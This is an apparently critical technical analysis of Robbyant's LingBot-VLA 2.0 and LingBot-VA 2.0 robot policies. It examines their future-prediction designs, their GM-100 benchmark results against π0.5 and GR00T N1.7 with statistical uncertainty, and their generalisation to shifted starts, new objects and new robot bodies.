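How the prediction task connects to the rest of the network also matters. *Where Predictive Supervision Goes Shapes What VLA Policies Learn* (2026) warns that a network may learn to predict the future through a side path that barely changes how it processes pictures for action. In a test on five real-robot tasks in *Forward Dynamics Models* (2026), policies did better when the prediction could use the network's features for the planned action and its errors helped train those features. LingBot-VLA 2.0 appears to lack this link, because its queries are grouped with the picture and text tokens, which receive no information from the action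 tokens.

### Is it enough to predict during training?

A policy can learn by predicting the future during training, then skip that step when the robot is running. This saves time, and Yuan, Dong and colleagues found that it had little effect on success rates. On RoboTwin, their policy scored 91.8% without generating future video at run time, while two versions that did generate it scored 90.6% and 91.3%. Their policy took 190 milliseconds per chunk, compared with 810 for the slower of the other two.

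Kapoor, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *iWAM*, got a very different result by testing on unfamiliar tasks. They trained policies on DROID, a large collection of recordings from one type of robot arm in 564 scenes, and then tested them in places absent from the data:

| Success rate (%) | Predicts only in training | Generates the future while running | iWAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three simulated tasks | 9.2 | 96.7 | 93.3 |
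| Three real-robot tasks | 13.3 | 80.0 | 85.0 |

With 60 real trials for each policy, the gap between 13.3% and 80.0% is far too large to be due to chance. On LIBERO, where the test tasks resemble the training data, the first two policies scored within about a point of each other. *WAMotor* (2026) cites further work showing that policies can become less robust in unfamiliar conditions when they stop predicting the future at run time.

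The two findings are consistent if a policy can rely on learned habits in familiar settings but needs an explicit picture of the goal in new ones. The iWAM column suggests a faster way to provide that picture. iWAM runs the video model once and uses its internal features, which in simulation was about six times as fast as generating the future in many steps. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the features must represent one future, because a mixture of several doesn't determine which movement the robot should make.

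LingBot-VLA 2.0 falls between these designs. It never generates a future picture, but its future query carries a prediction into the action expert, if the action tokens can use it. That prediction takes little compute, but it blends possible futures together. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, it should help least when several outcomes are possible, such as when the robot could push the ball around either side of an obstacle.

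But their result doesn't prove that a policy must imagine the future, since π0.5 succeeded in 65% of the simulated trials without doing so. The 9.2% score is therefore partly due to that particular design, which had little to rely on besides its video model.

### What LingBot-VA 2.0 does differently

LingBot-VA 2.0 uses its predictions directly to choose movements:

1. An encoder compresses the camera pictures into a much smaller set of numbers.
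2. A video expert predicts what those numbers will be after the next chunk. In the ball task, this might describe the ball lying just in front of the box.
3. An action expert works out which movements would lead from the present scene to the predicted one.

If the robot waited for all this before every chunk, it would keep stopping. So the model prepares the next chunk while the robot is still carrying out the current one. It predicts the result of the current movement and plans from there. When the real pictures arrive, they replace the prediction. Zhang and colleagues explain that without this correction, the model would keep building on its own predicted video and stop responding to what actually happened.

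The prediction here takes the robot's current movement into account, unlike the future query in LingBot-VLA 2.0. But planning ahead can delay corrections. If the gripper misses the ball, the model has already prepared the next chunk for a rolling ball, and the correction only affects the chunk after that.

Robotics 24/7's *Robbyant launches LingBot-VA 2.0 embodied-native world-action model* (2026) reports Robbyant's claim that models adapted from ordinary video generators are too slow for robots, and that building one specifically for control solves this. The first version needed 927 milliseconds per chunk, and speeding it up took substantial engineering. Cutting the denoising steps from five for video and ten for actions to two for each reduced the time to 466 milliseconds. Lower numerical precision, faster attention and less software overhead reduced it to 142.

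Zhang and colleagues give the final speed as 225 Hz, which is the 32 movements in each chunk divided by 0.142 seconds. The robot can get a new chunk only about seven times a second, so it doesn't react 225 times a second.

| | LingBot-VLA 2.0 | LingBot-VA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Future prediction while running | One query's features, from the same pass that processes the pictures | Compressed future video, generated for each chunk |
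| Parameters needed while running | About 6 billion | About 13.6 billion |
| Memory for them at 16 bits each | About 12 gigabytes | About 27 gigabytes |
| Robbyant's time per chunk | Under 130 milliseconds | 142 milliseconds after optimisation |

The times may come from different hardware, but they suggest that the main difference is now memory use rather than speed. An RTX 4090 has 24 gigabytes of memory, so LingBot-VA 2.0 wouldn't fit at 16 bits, although it probably would at the 8 bits that Robbyant uses for most of its layers.

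Nearly all the extra computation for predicting the near future in LingBot-VLA 2.0 happens during training. SourcePulse's *lingbot-vla-v2 by Robbyant* lists both teachers among the files developers need to train the model, and the teachers have to process the present and future pictures for every example. A working robot doesn't need the teachers. It also doesn't need to turn the queries back into depth or feature images, a step Wu and colleagues describe as inessential for generating actions.

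LingBot-VA 2.0 averaged 93.6% on RoboTwin 2.0, against 87.6% for LingBot-VLA 1.0 with depth. Zhang and colleagues tested it on real robots against π0.5 and its predecessor. Robbyant hasn't published a test of its two new models on the same real tasks, so a buyer can't yet tell whether generating the future at run time justifies using more than twice the memory.

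## How well does it do two-armed tabletop tasks?

Robbyant's main test of version 2.0 compared it with version 1.0 and two rival models on nine tabletop tasks, using two robots. Version 2.0 had the highest average progress score on both robots. It also had the highest success rate on one robot and tied with version 1.0 on the other. But its lead over the stronger rival, π0.5, is small and disappears without two of the nine tasks.

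### Where the tasks come from

The tasks come from GM-100, which Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) present in *The Great March 100* as a first step towards a "robot learning Olympics". They reviewed the tasks in earlier robot datasets and found the same few actions repeated, mostly picking things up and holding them. A model can do well on a test of these actions and still fail at less common ones.

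They built a more varied list in three stages:

1. They collected tasks from earlier work and removed the duplicates.
2. They added actions from research on how people handle objects, including rare ones. Qwen3, a language model from Alibaba, named suitable objects for each action and wrote candidate tasks.
3. Qwen3 rated how feasible each task was for a robot, and five human experts made the final choice.

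Wang and colleagues deliberately ignored usefulness when choosing the tasks for GM-100, so the list includes threading hawthorn berries onto a skewer and slicing clay with a knife. A good score is evidence of general skill in handling objects, but weaker evidence that a robot is ready for a particular job.

The benchmark specifies objects that anyone can buy, many of them from the shopping site Taobao. It comes with over 13,000 demonstrations. For each task, 100 are for training and another 30 are for setting up the test, so every model starts from the same 30 arrangements of objects. In January, Robbyant departed from this protocol by training on 130 demonstrations per task and running 15 trials.

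Robbyant helped make the benchmark. Most of its 20 authors are from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the Shanghai Innovation Institute, but Kecheng Zheng, Qian Zhu and Ran Cheng worked at Robbyant. All three also co-wrote the LingBot-VLA 1.0 paper, as did the benchmark's first author, Ziyu Wang, and its corresponding author, Yong-Lu Li. Of these five, only Zheng co-wrote the version 2.0 report.

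Robbyant was already familiar with the tasks when it trained version 2.0, and it ran the tests itself. The announcement carried by 快科技 makes this easy to miss, because it describes the results as based on Shanghai Jiao Tong University's GM-100 evaluation. The overlap doesn't mean that the tasks favour Robbyant's models, and π0.5 did better than version 2.0 on many of them.

### The nine tasks and their scoring

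| Task | What the robot has to do | Scored steps |
|---|---|---|
| Block sorting | Line up four blocks from largest to smallest | 8 |
| Retrieve keychain | Open a drawer, take out a keychain and put it down in front | 4 |
| Replace paper roll | Take the empty core off a holder and fit a new roll | 4 |
| Sort snacks | Put three kinds of snack into the right containers | 6 |
| Pack eggs | Put four eggs into a tray | 8 |
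| Pick out toy bones | Take two toy bones off a plate | 4 |
| Push ball into box | Push a ball across the table into a box | 2 |
| Take bowl out of microwave | Open the door, take out the bowl and close the door | 4 |
| Tool packing | Put four tools into a toolbox and close it | 5 |

Wu and colleagues don't explain why they chose these nine tasks. The choice may matter, because π0.5 succeeded in 32% of trials on the AgileX robot here, compared with 17% across all 100 tasks in January. Either these tasks are easier than most, or something about the training or testing changed.

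Each step of a task is worth a fixed number of points, and the points add up to 100. In the paper roll task, the robot earns 22 points for removing the empty core, 22 for putting it on a tray, 22 for picking up the new roll and 34 for fitting it. A robot that does everything except fit the new roll gets a progress score of 66.

Robbyant tested the models in what it calls the generalist setting. For each robot, it trained one policy per model on all nine tasks together, with a written instruction specifying which task to do. This is harder than training a separate policy for each task, because the network has to learn nine skills with one set of weights and use the right one. It is also closer to what a buyer would want, since few people need a robot that can do only one task, such as packing eggs.

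The "generalist" test measures only how well one policy can do several familiar tasks on a familiar robot. All the policies had trained on demonstrations of the nine tasks, each robot had its own policy, and both kinds of robot were in version 2.0's pre-training data. 快科技's item presents the results as a sign of stronger generalisation across robot bodies, but this set-up can't test that.

### How many trials were there?

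Wu and colleagues don't give the number of trials for these tests, but it was almost certainly ten per task, because all 72 success rates are multiples of 10%. Fifteen trials couldn't produce a rate of 10%, and with twenty, about half of the rates between 0% and 100% should end in a 5, but none do.

The progress scores are also consistent with ten trials. Each completed 22-point step of the paper-roll task would then add 2.2 points to the average. On the AgileX robot, version 2.0 succeeded in 20% of trials at this task and had an average progress score of 55.2. Two complete successes contribute 20 points, and the other 35.2 points equal exactly 16 steps. The other seven paper-roll results also work out to whole numbers of steps.

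From this we can work out counts that Wu and colleagues don't publish. In the eight trials where version 2.0 failed to replace the roll, it completed 16 of the 24 earlier steps. π0.5 failed nine times but completed 24 of the 27 earlier steps, so it usually got as far as holding the new roll and then couldn't fit it.

### The rival models

Physical Intelligence released π0.5 on 22 April 2025, mainly to let robots work in places absent from their training data, such as an unfamiliar kitchen. Nvidia (2026) released GR00T N1.7 in early access on 17 April 2026, for humanoid robots and with a licence that allows commercial use. It replaces GR00T N1.6, which Robbyant tested in January.

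Physical Intelligence had newer models by July 2026. It had announced π*0.6, which also learns from the robot's own experience, in November 2025, and *π0.7* (2026) followed in April. The company reported that π0.7 could match specialist policies at many delicate tasks without separate training for each one. Robbyant probably couldn't have tested π0.7, because Physical Intelligence only opened its latest models to outside developers in October 2026, through a test version of its online service.

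Other omissions are harder to explain. Wu and colleagues cite Xiaomi-Robotics-0, which its developers describe as open-source, as well as Qwen-VLA and Wall-OSS-0.5, but report no results for any of them. Wall-OSS-0.5 is the successor to WALL-OSS, which they tested in January. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), which describes a model trained on more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings, appeared in the same month as version 2.0, too late to include. The scores therefore compare version 2.0 with only two well-known models, one of them more than a year old, and can't establish whether it was the best available in July.

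It isn't clear which of the two rivals, π0.5 or GR00T N1.7, is stronger. π0.5 did much better in Robbyant's tests, but *LM-X* (2026), which describes a competing model, reports the opposite. Its developers gave both rivals the same demonstrations and ran 20 trials of each of seven tasks, on four kinds of robot. GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 50.7% of trials and π0.5 in 36.4%. With 140 trials per model, that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The ranking seems to depend on the robots, the tasks and how each team trains the models, so a lead in Robbyant's tests may not hold in another laboratory.

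### The results

| Average over nine tasks (%) | AgileX progress | AgileX success | Galaxea progress | Galaxea success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VLA 2.0 | 66.2 | 34.4 | 34.6 | 15.6 |
| LingBot-VLA 1.0 | 58.2 | 30.0 | 32.7 | 15.6 |
| π0.5 | 59.1 | 32.2 | 27.4 | 8.9 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 36.3 | 17.8 | 16.4 | 5.6 |

Even the best policy failed in about two out of three trials on the AgileX Cobot Magic and five out of six on the Galaxea R1 Pro.

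The averages hide very large differences between tasks. Here is the number of successes in each set of ten trials, assuming there were ten:

| Task | AgileX: 2.0 | 1.0 | π0.5 | GR00T | Galaxea: 2.0 | 1.0 | π0.5 | GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block sorting | 0 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieve keychain | 10 | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace paper roll | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
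| Sort snacks | 1 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pack eggs | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pick out toy bones | 9 | 7 | 10 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Push ball into box | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Take bowl out of microwave | 7 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Tool packing | 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total out of 90 | 31 | 27 | 29 | 16 | 14 | 14 | 8 | 5 |

On the AgileX robot, version 2.0 had more successes than π0.5 on three tasks, the same number on one and fewer on five. It still came out ahead overall because of large leads on two tasks. It retrieved the keychain ten times, compared with twice for π0.5, and took out the bowl seven times, while π0.5 never did. On the other seven tasks, version 2.0 succeeded in 20.0% of trials and π0.5 in 38.6%.

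Leaving those two tasks out shows how much the ranking depends on which tasks Robbyant happened to include, though it doesn't give a fairer score, since version 2.0 earned those successes. The progress scores follow a similar pattern. Across both robots, version 2.0 scored higher than π0.5 in six of the 18 comparisons and lower in 11, even though its average was about seven points higher on each robot.

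One task involves opening a drawer, and the other involves opening a door. Version 1.0 was already much better than π0.5 at both on the AgileX robot, so most of the advantage predates version 2.0. It could come from Robbyant's training data, but the company hasn't tested that.

### Short tasks and long ones

Sorting the AgileX results by the number of steps shows a pattern that Wu and colleagues don't discuss:

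| Successes on the AgileX robot | 2.0 | 1.0 | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five tasks with two to four steps | 30 of 50 | 22 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Four tasks with five to eight steps | 1 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

Version 2.0 succeeded twice as often as π0.5 on the short tasks, but it completed a long task only once, compared with 14 times for π0.5. That difference would be very unlikely if the two models were equally good at the long tasks. It should still be treated with some caution, because splitting up results after seeing them makes it easy to find a striking pattern. On the Galaxea robot, no model completed any of the four long tasks.

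Performance should drop somewhat on longer tasks. If a policy gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes four steps in 66% of trials and eight steps in 43%. But π0.5 had to complete the same steps, and it did about as well on the long tasks as on the short ones.

Version 2.0 usually completed two longer tasks in Robbyant's mobile tests when the conditions were familiar, so length can't be the whole problem for it either. All four long tabletop tasks also require the robot to handle several objects one after another. A policy that is given only the current picture has to work out from it which objects are already in place. It is unknown whether version 2.0 fails because it gets this wrong.

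### Is it better than version 1.0?

Robbyant's central claim is that version 2.0 generalises better than version 1.0, so comparing the two matters more than comparing version 2.0 with its rivals. On the AgileX robot, version 2.0 succeeded four more times than version 1.0. It did better on the tasks with the keychain, the toy bones and the ball, worse on those with the blocks, the eggs and the tools, and equally well on the other three.

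On the Galaxea robot, versions 1.0 and 2.0 each had 14 successes, though Wu and colleagues compare version 2.0's average only with π0.5's when they discuss that robot. Version 2.0 was better at replacing the paper roll (four successes against none) and picking out toy bones (seven against four). These gains were offset by the microwave task, where it succeeded in three of ten trials and version 1.0 succeeded in all ten. Luck is a poor explanation for a drop that large, although one unusual result is less surprising among 18 comparisons between the two versions.

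Version 1.0's microwave result also contains an error. Its success rate is 100%, but its progress score is 97.5, which means it missed one of the 40 steps in ten trials and so completed at most nine trials. If the progress score is correct, version 1.0 had 13 successes on the Galaxea robot, one fewer than version 2.0.

Wu and colleagues also don't say whether they reran the variant of version 1.0 with depth training or the one without. In January the two variants differed by about three percentage points on the AgileX robot and two on the Galaxea, similar to the gap between versions 1.0 and 2.0 in July.

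### How much could be luck?

On the AgileX robot, version 2.0 succeeded in 31 trials and π0.5 in 29, so different outcomes in three trials could have reversed their order. Combining the results from both robots gives a larger sample, in which version 2.0 succeeded in 45 of 180 trials (25.0%), version 1.0 in 41 (22.8%), π0.5 in 37 (20.6%) and GR00T N1.7 in 21 (11.7%).

The usual way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true difference 95% of the time. For two success rates p₁ and p₂, from n₁ and n₂ trials:

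standard error = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ )

interval = (p₁ − p₂) ± 1.96 × standard error

Version 2.0 and π0.5 differ by 4.4 percentage points, and the standard error is also 4.4 points. The interval is 4.4 ± 8.7, or about −4 to 13. Two equally good models would differ by at least 4.4 points about a third of the time.

| Version 2.0 compared with | Difference in success rate | Interval from 180 trials each | Interval treating the nine tasks as a sample |
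|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 2 points | −7 to 11 | −12 to 17 |
| π0.5 | 4 points | −4 to 13 | −16 to 25 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 13 points | 5 to 21 | −6 to 33 |

The chance of success clearly ranges from almost nothing to almost certain, depending on the task and the robot, but the first set of intervals treats all 180 trials as independent attempts with the same chance. If the aim is only to compare the models on these nine tasks and two robots, accounting for this variation makes the interval narrower. For π0.5 it becomes roughly −2 to 11, which still includes zero.

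A buyer is more likely to care about other tasks, and the first intervals are too narrow for predicting results on those. The last column gives wider intervals by treating each task as a single observation. Over both robots, version 2.0's success rate was 50 points higher than π0.5's on the microwave task and 30 points lower on block sorting. With gaps that vary this much, nine tasks are too few to predict the average gap on others. The wider intervals are also rough, because the nine tasks aren't a proper random sample. Even the lead over GR00T N1.7, which is very unlikely to be luck on these tasks, might not hold on a different set.

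None of the intervals account for chance variation between training runs. Robbyant reports a single score for each model on each robot, apparently from one trained policy. Training the same model again on the same demonstrations would produce a slightly different policy, which might do noticeably better or worse.

More trials would reduce the first kind of uncertainty. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4.4 points, Robbyant would need about 1,400 trials per model. That number is reasonable for the company, which ran 1,500 per model on each robot in January. Those trials covered 100 tasks, so they also gave a much better idea of how the models would do on other tasks.

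This test is therefore fairly strong evidence that version 2.0 beats GR00T N1.7 on these nine tasks when Robbyant does the training. It is too weak to show that version 2.0 beats π0.5 or version 1.0, though it doesn't rule out a useful improvement over both.

### How Wu and colleagues explain the results

Wu and colleagues credit the gains to the use of predictions about the near future and to the new vision-language model, which they say is better at finding the object an instruction refers to. They cite the results for the keychain on the AgileX robot, where success rose from 60% to 100%, and for the toy bones on both robots.

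These examples fit the explanation, but other results don't. On the Galaxea robot, all four models had a progress score of zero on the keychain task, so none of them opened the drawer in 40 trials. In Robbyant's January results, every model also scored zero on this robot in task 20, which is the keychain task's number in the July report. The problem may well be the robot, the drawer or the demonstrations. If so, this task wouldn't show any improvement in the network's ability to find objects.

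Predicting the near future should help most with pushing the ball. Getting the ball moving towards the box is worth 30 of the 100 points. Judging by the progress scores, version 2.0 did at least this in 15 of 20 trials across both robots, and version 1.0 did in three. Prediction may have contributed to this improvement, but π0.5 also managed 15 without Robbyant's method.

Commenting on the gap between progress and success, Wu and colleagues write that the model often makes partial progress and then fails at the final precise placement, release or completion step. The scores suggest that it also misses earlier steps. If version 2.0 had packed all four tools each time and failed only to close the toolbox, its progress score on the AgileX robot would have been 80. It was 60, so on average the model missed two of the five steps. On the block and egg tasks, it completed around half of the eight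 steps. Their description better fits π0.5's attempts at the paper roll, where it usually got the new roll into the gripper but not onto the holder.

Wu and colleagues attribute the lower scores on the Galaxea R1 Pro to differences between the two robots. That may be right, but in their January tests, version 1.0 with depth did slightly better on the R1 Pro than on the AgileX robot. The choice of tasks, or the switch to one policy for all of them, probably explains some of the gap in July.

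### Has anyone else run the test?

No group outside Robbyant appears to have published GM-100 results for version 2.0. *RoboSeed*, the outside evaluation, used simulated tasks. Wang and colleagues run a website where researchers can upload their own GM-100 results with video evidence, and they offer to check results for open-source models whose developers submit the weights. Version 2.0's weights are public, so another laboratory with one of the two robots could repeat Robbyant's test.

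Wang and colleagues don't expect such tests to be perfectly fair, because scores still depend on the tester's skill and conditions in the room. A tester who knows which model is running might unintentionally place a block where that model can reach it more easily. In January, Robbyant reduced this risk by testing the models in random order on the same machine. In its July report, Robbyant doesn't mention the order or whether the testers knew which model they were testing.

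The benchmark's own paper does provide a rough check on π0.5. Wang and colleagues trained a separate π0.5 policy for each of ten tasks on a different two-armed robot, the Dobot Xtrainer:

| Model, on ten GM-100 tasks | Progress (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, trained from scratch | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| π0, the predecessor of π0.5 | 32.1 | 4.4 |
| π0.5 | 53.9 | 24.9 |

π0.5's scores are close to the 59.1% progress and 32.2% success that Robbyant measured on the AgileX robot. The tasks, robot and training were different, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but they give no reason to think that Robbyant handicapped π0.5 overall.

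The oddest result in Robbyant's test, which remains unsettled, is that π0.5 never opened the microwave door on the AgileX robot. This would be the most useful result for another laboratory to try to repeat, because if π0.5 had taken out the bowl in three of those ten trials, it would have had 32 successes to version 2.0's 31.

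## Does its skill carry over to new conditions and new robot bodies?

In Robbyant's tests, version 2.0 did much worse when conditions changed slightly. Across two long household tasks, it succeeded in 19 of 30 trials in familiar conditions, but in only 8 of 30 when the robots started up to 10 centimetres from their usual spot and, in one of the tasks, had to handle unfamiliar objects. It is not yet clear whether the model can control an unfamiliar robot, because Robbyant hasn't published a test on one.

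### What "generalising" can mean

A policy can meet at least four kinds of change, and a good result on one says little about the others.

| What is new | Example | Did Robbyant test it? |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | The robot starts 10 centimetres to the left of its usual spot | Yes, for cleaning a stove |
| Objects | The robot has to pick up a kind of fruit that was in no demonstration | Only together with new positions |
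| The job, on a familiar body | The model has pre-training data from the robot, and gets demonstrations of the task | Yes, in every test |
| The body | The model has no pre-training data from the robot | No |

Even the tests in the last row vary widely in difficulty. Ai, Christensen and Su argue in *Intelligence Across Embodiments* (2026) that calling a robot "unseen" is not very informative unless researchers also report how it differs from the robots in training. They separate zero-shot tests, in which the model gets no data from the new robot, from few-shot tests, in which it gets a little. The test is easier still if the model has already trained on data from the same robot doing other tasks, because it has had a chance to learn how the robot's joints respond.

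Ai and colleagues also ask what the policy has to change when it moves to a new robot. Often the gripper can follow the same path on both robots, and only the joint angles differ. But if one robot unfolds a shirt by shaking it, its motions might not help a slower robot, which can't shake hard enough and has to unfold the shirt step by step.

### Two long tasks on moving robots

Robbyant tested the model with new positions and objects on two mobile robots. One of them, the Astribot S1, has two seven-jointed arms, a torso, a head and a base that can roll in any direction. It had to collect a drink and two pieces of fruit from a kitchen island, carry them in a basket to a refrigerator, put them inside and close the door.

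The other robot was an AgileX Cobot Magic base with two six-jointed arms from the Chinese company ARX. It had to drive to a stove, move a pot rack out of the way, wipe off foam with a sponge, and put the rack and a pot back. The base steers by turning its two drive wheels at different speeds, so it can't slide sideways to correct a bad approach.

Wu and colleagues ran 15 trials of each model in each of two settings. In the familiar setting, the starting position and objects matched the training data. In what they call the out-of-distribution setting, they moved the starting position by up to 10 centimetres forwards, backwards, left or right. For the refrigerator task, they also replaced the fruit and the bottle with kinds of object that the policy hadn't trained on.

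| Task | Conditions | Successes in 15 trials: 2.0 | π0.5 | Progress (%): 2.0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill refrigerator | Familiar | 9 (60.0%) | 7 (46.7%) | 77.1 | 65.3 |
| Fill refrigerator | Shifted start and new objects | 2 (13.3%) | 1 (6.7%) | 37.0 | 30.3 |
| Clean stove | Familiar | 10 (66.7%) | 9 (60.0%) | 84.3 | 79.9 |
| Clean stove | Shifted start | 6 (40.0%) | 5 (33.3%) | 67.5 | 62.5 |

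In the unfamiliar conditions, version 2.0 had only one more success than π0.5 on each task. Wu and colleagues write that it keeps "a clear advantage" there, and that the success rates suggest it is more robust. Over all four settings, version 2.0 succeeded in 27 of 60 trials and π0.5 in 22 of 60, a difference of 8 percentage points with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −9 to 26.

Version 2.0 led in all four settings, which would happen at most one time in 16 if the two models were equally good. A small real advantage is therefore plausible, but one training run per model isn't enough to establish it.

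The claim that version 2.0 is more robust has weaker support. Its lead over π0.5 shrank from three successes in familiar conditions to two in unfamiliar ones, whereas the lead should have grown if version 2.0 coped better with change. Both models lost well over half of their successes in unfamiliar conditions.

That loss is the clearest result in the table. With the two models combined, successes fell from 35 in 60 trials to 14 in 60, which is far too large a drop to be luck. A shifted start probably lowers the success rate by itself, since combined successes at the stove fell from 19 in 30 to 11 in 30 with the same objects. Someone wheeling a robot to its starting mark by hand could easily be 10 centimetres off, so a buyer would need to either collect demonstrations from a wider range of starting points or add a system that parks the robot accurately.

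Robbyant ran neither version 1.0 nor Nvidia's GR00T on these tasks. The results therefore can't show whether version 2.0 improved on version 1.0 here.

### Why the refrigerator task suffers more

Wu and colleagues say the larger drop on the refrigerator task is expected, because both the starting position and the objects changed. But the refrigerator task is also longer, with 11 scored steps compared with seven for the stove task, so small losses at each step add up to more.

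A rough calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose every step of a task is equally reliable and the robot has to complete all of them:

success rate = (reliability per step) ^ (number of steps)

At the stove, success rates of 66.7% and 40.0% correspond to about 94% and 88% reliability per step. If reliability on the refrigerator task also fell to 88% per step, its success rate would be about 24%, or three or four successes in 15 trials, and version 2.0 had two. The shifted start and the task's length could therefore account for most of the drop, and the new objects might have done little harm. Another 15 refrigerator trials per model, with a shifted start and the original objects, would separate the effect of the start from that of the objects.

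The progress scores suggest that the new objects did cause some trouble, however. If every successful run earned the full 100 points, the failed runs must have earned the following on average:

| Average points in failed runs | LingBot-VLA 2.0 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigerator, familiar | 43 | 35 |
| Refrigerator, shifted start and new objects | 27 | 25 |
| Stove, familiar | 53 | 50 |
| Stove, shifted start | 46 | 44 |

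Reaching the kitchen island and putting all three items in the basket is worth 35 points. In unfamiliar conditions, version 2.0's failed runs averaged less than that, so at least some of them went wrong before the robot turned towards the refrigerator. The island is where the robot first has to pick up the new objects, but it is also where a bad starting position would first cause a missed grasp.

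At the stove, the robot has earned 36 points once it picks up the sponge, and wiping earns another 18. An average of 46 therefore suggests that a typical failed run ends around the middle of the task. This is only a rough guide, because a run that drops one piece of fruit and carries on can score as much as one that stops halfway. The two models score similarly in failed runs, so there is little sign that version 2.0 gets much further before it fails.

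### The claim about robot bodies

In its press release, Robbyant says the GM-100 results demonstrate "superior cross-morphology generalization". But the GM-100 tests used only robot bodies that were in the pre-training data, and each body had its own policy. The Astribot S1 was in that data too.

The AgileX base with ARX arms is the closest to a new body in Robbyant's tests, because the pre-training data includes no base movements from either company's robots. The policy still finished the job in 10 of 15 trials under familiar conditions, which is encouraging but only one more than π0.5 finished.

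It is reasonable to say that LingBot-VLA 2.0 generalises in the weaker sense that one set of pre-trained weights is a good starting point for many robots. Robbyant started from the same weights on four set-ups, ranging from a tabletop robot with 14 degrees of freedom to a robot with 25. Version 2.0 had a higher average success rate and progress score than π0.5 on all four. It can also coordinate a torso, head, base and two arms through an 11-step job, which Robbyant never attempted with version 1.0.

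Across all four set-ups, version 2.0 succeeded in 72 of 240 trials and π0.5, a well-known rival, in 59. The gap is about 5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −3 to 13. Version 2.0 is therefore a good starting point in that it is probably at least about as good as π0.5 on robots that version 2.0 was trained on.

Even a much larger lead wouldn't show that the 20 robot bodies caused it, because version 2.0 differs from the other models in many other ways.

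### An experiment that would settle it

The most direct test is to leave one robot out of pre-training. Robbyant could train one model on all 20 robot designs and another on 19, replacing the missing robot's hours with extra hours from the others to keep the total the same. It would then test both models on the missing robot, first with no demonstrations, then with ten per task, then with the usual hundred or so. Testing a third model with no robot pre-training would show how well a model does with the demonstrations but without that pre-training.

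If the 19-robot model performed nearly as well as the 20-robot one, the skill would clearly carry over to a new body. If it did no better than the model without pre-training, the skill would not have carried over to that robot.

The difficulty of the test would depend largely on which robot is left out. Leaving out the AgileX would make it easy, because the ARX Lift2 and the UR7e also have two six-jointed arms with grippers. Leaving out the Astribot S1 would make it much harder, because it is the only robot in the data that uses every slot for the waist, head and base. Testing one easy case and one hard case would be more informative than testing two similar robots.

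A second experiment would show whether the variety of robots itself helps. Robbyant could pre-train three models on 3,000 hours of data each, using three robots for the first, ten for the second and 19 for the third, then test each model on the robot left out of all three. If the hours weren't equal, an improvement might come from having more data.

Neither experiment needs the full 60,000 hours, and Robbyant has already done a 3,000-hour run with version 1.0. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 40% would require about 350 trials per model, far fewer than Robbyant ran in January.

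### New robots, with some demonstrations

Other groups have run parts of this experiment, and their results suggest that a model may not need pre-training on many robot bodies to adapt to a new one.

In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of RDT, an existing robot policy. One had been trained on Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of about 2.4 million recordings from 22 kinds of robot, and the other on about a million recordings from a single design, the AgiBot G1. The team then gave both 100 demonstrations of each of five tasks on the AgileX Cobot Magic, the same kind of robot Robbyant used for GM-100.

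The version trained on only one robot scored 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the version trained on many scored 0.38. The gap is about the size of its standard error, so the two are best treated as equal. In simulation with a Franka arm, the many-robot version did slightly better with 125 demonstrations per task, the two were level at 250, and the one-robot version did better with more. The many-robot version even had the advantage of training on Open X-Embodiment, which includes Franka arms.

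This doesn't show that variety is useless, because the datasets also differ in quality. Trained operators following one procedure recorded the AgiBot data, and Open X-Embodiment pools the work of many laboratories. Some of the researchers also work for AgiBot, which makes the robot and the dataset. Shi and colleagues claim only that pre-training on many robots isn't essential. That still weakens Robbyant's inference, because a policy can do well on the Cobot Magic after post-training even if its pre-training included no data from that robot.

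*Beyond Data Scaling* offers similar evidence. Its model trained on just two robots, a single Franka arm and a two-armed AgileX, yet it was a better starting point for a simulated Fourier GR-1 humanoid than a model without that training.

Pre-training on too little mixed data can even do harm. *HEX* (2026) describes a policy for humanoid robots and tests it on carrying a basket from a bed to a table. The policy succeeded in 53.3% of trials with no pre-training and 86.7% after pre-training on all the available sources. With only 10–20% of the pre-training data, it never succeeded. This is one task, and the percentages are consistent with only 15 trials per condition, but a drop from eight successes to none is unlikely to be chance. Robbyant has far more data in total, though perhaps not for every kind of body.

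Whether training on extra bodies helps may depend on how a model represents movement. *Cross-Embodiment Robot Foundation World Models with Latent Actions* (Huang, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2026) compares two designs for a model that predicts what a camera will see after a given movement. One design receives the recorded movements as numbers. The other learns its own code for movements by comparing each picture with the next. The team trained both on data from people, a humanoid and a Franka arm, then adapted them to a robot absent from that data, with two Franka arms and jointed hands. As the team added bodies to the training data, the design with learned codes did better on the new robot and the one with recorded numbers did worse.

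Huang and colleagues found that recorded numbers from different bodies formed separate clusters inside the network, even when all the bodies shared one input layer, while the learned codes overlapped. Robbyant's 55-slot format also feeds in recorded numbers, so version 2.0 may have the same problem. The study can't confirm this, because its models don't output movements directly and it used only three bodies.

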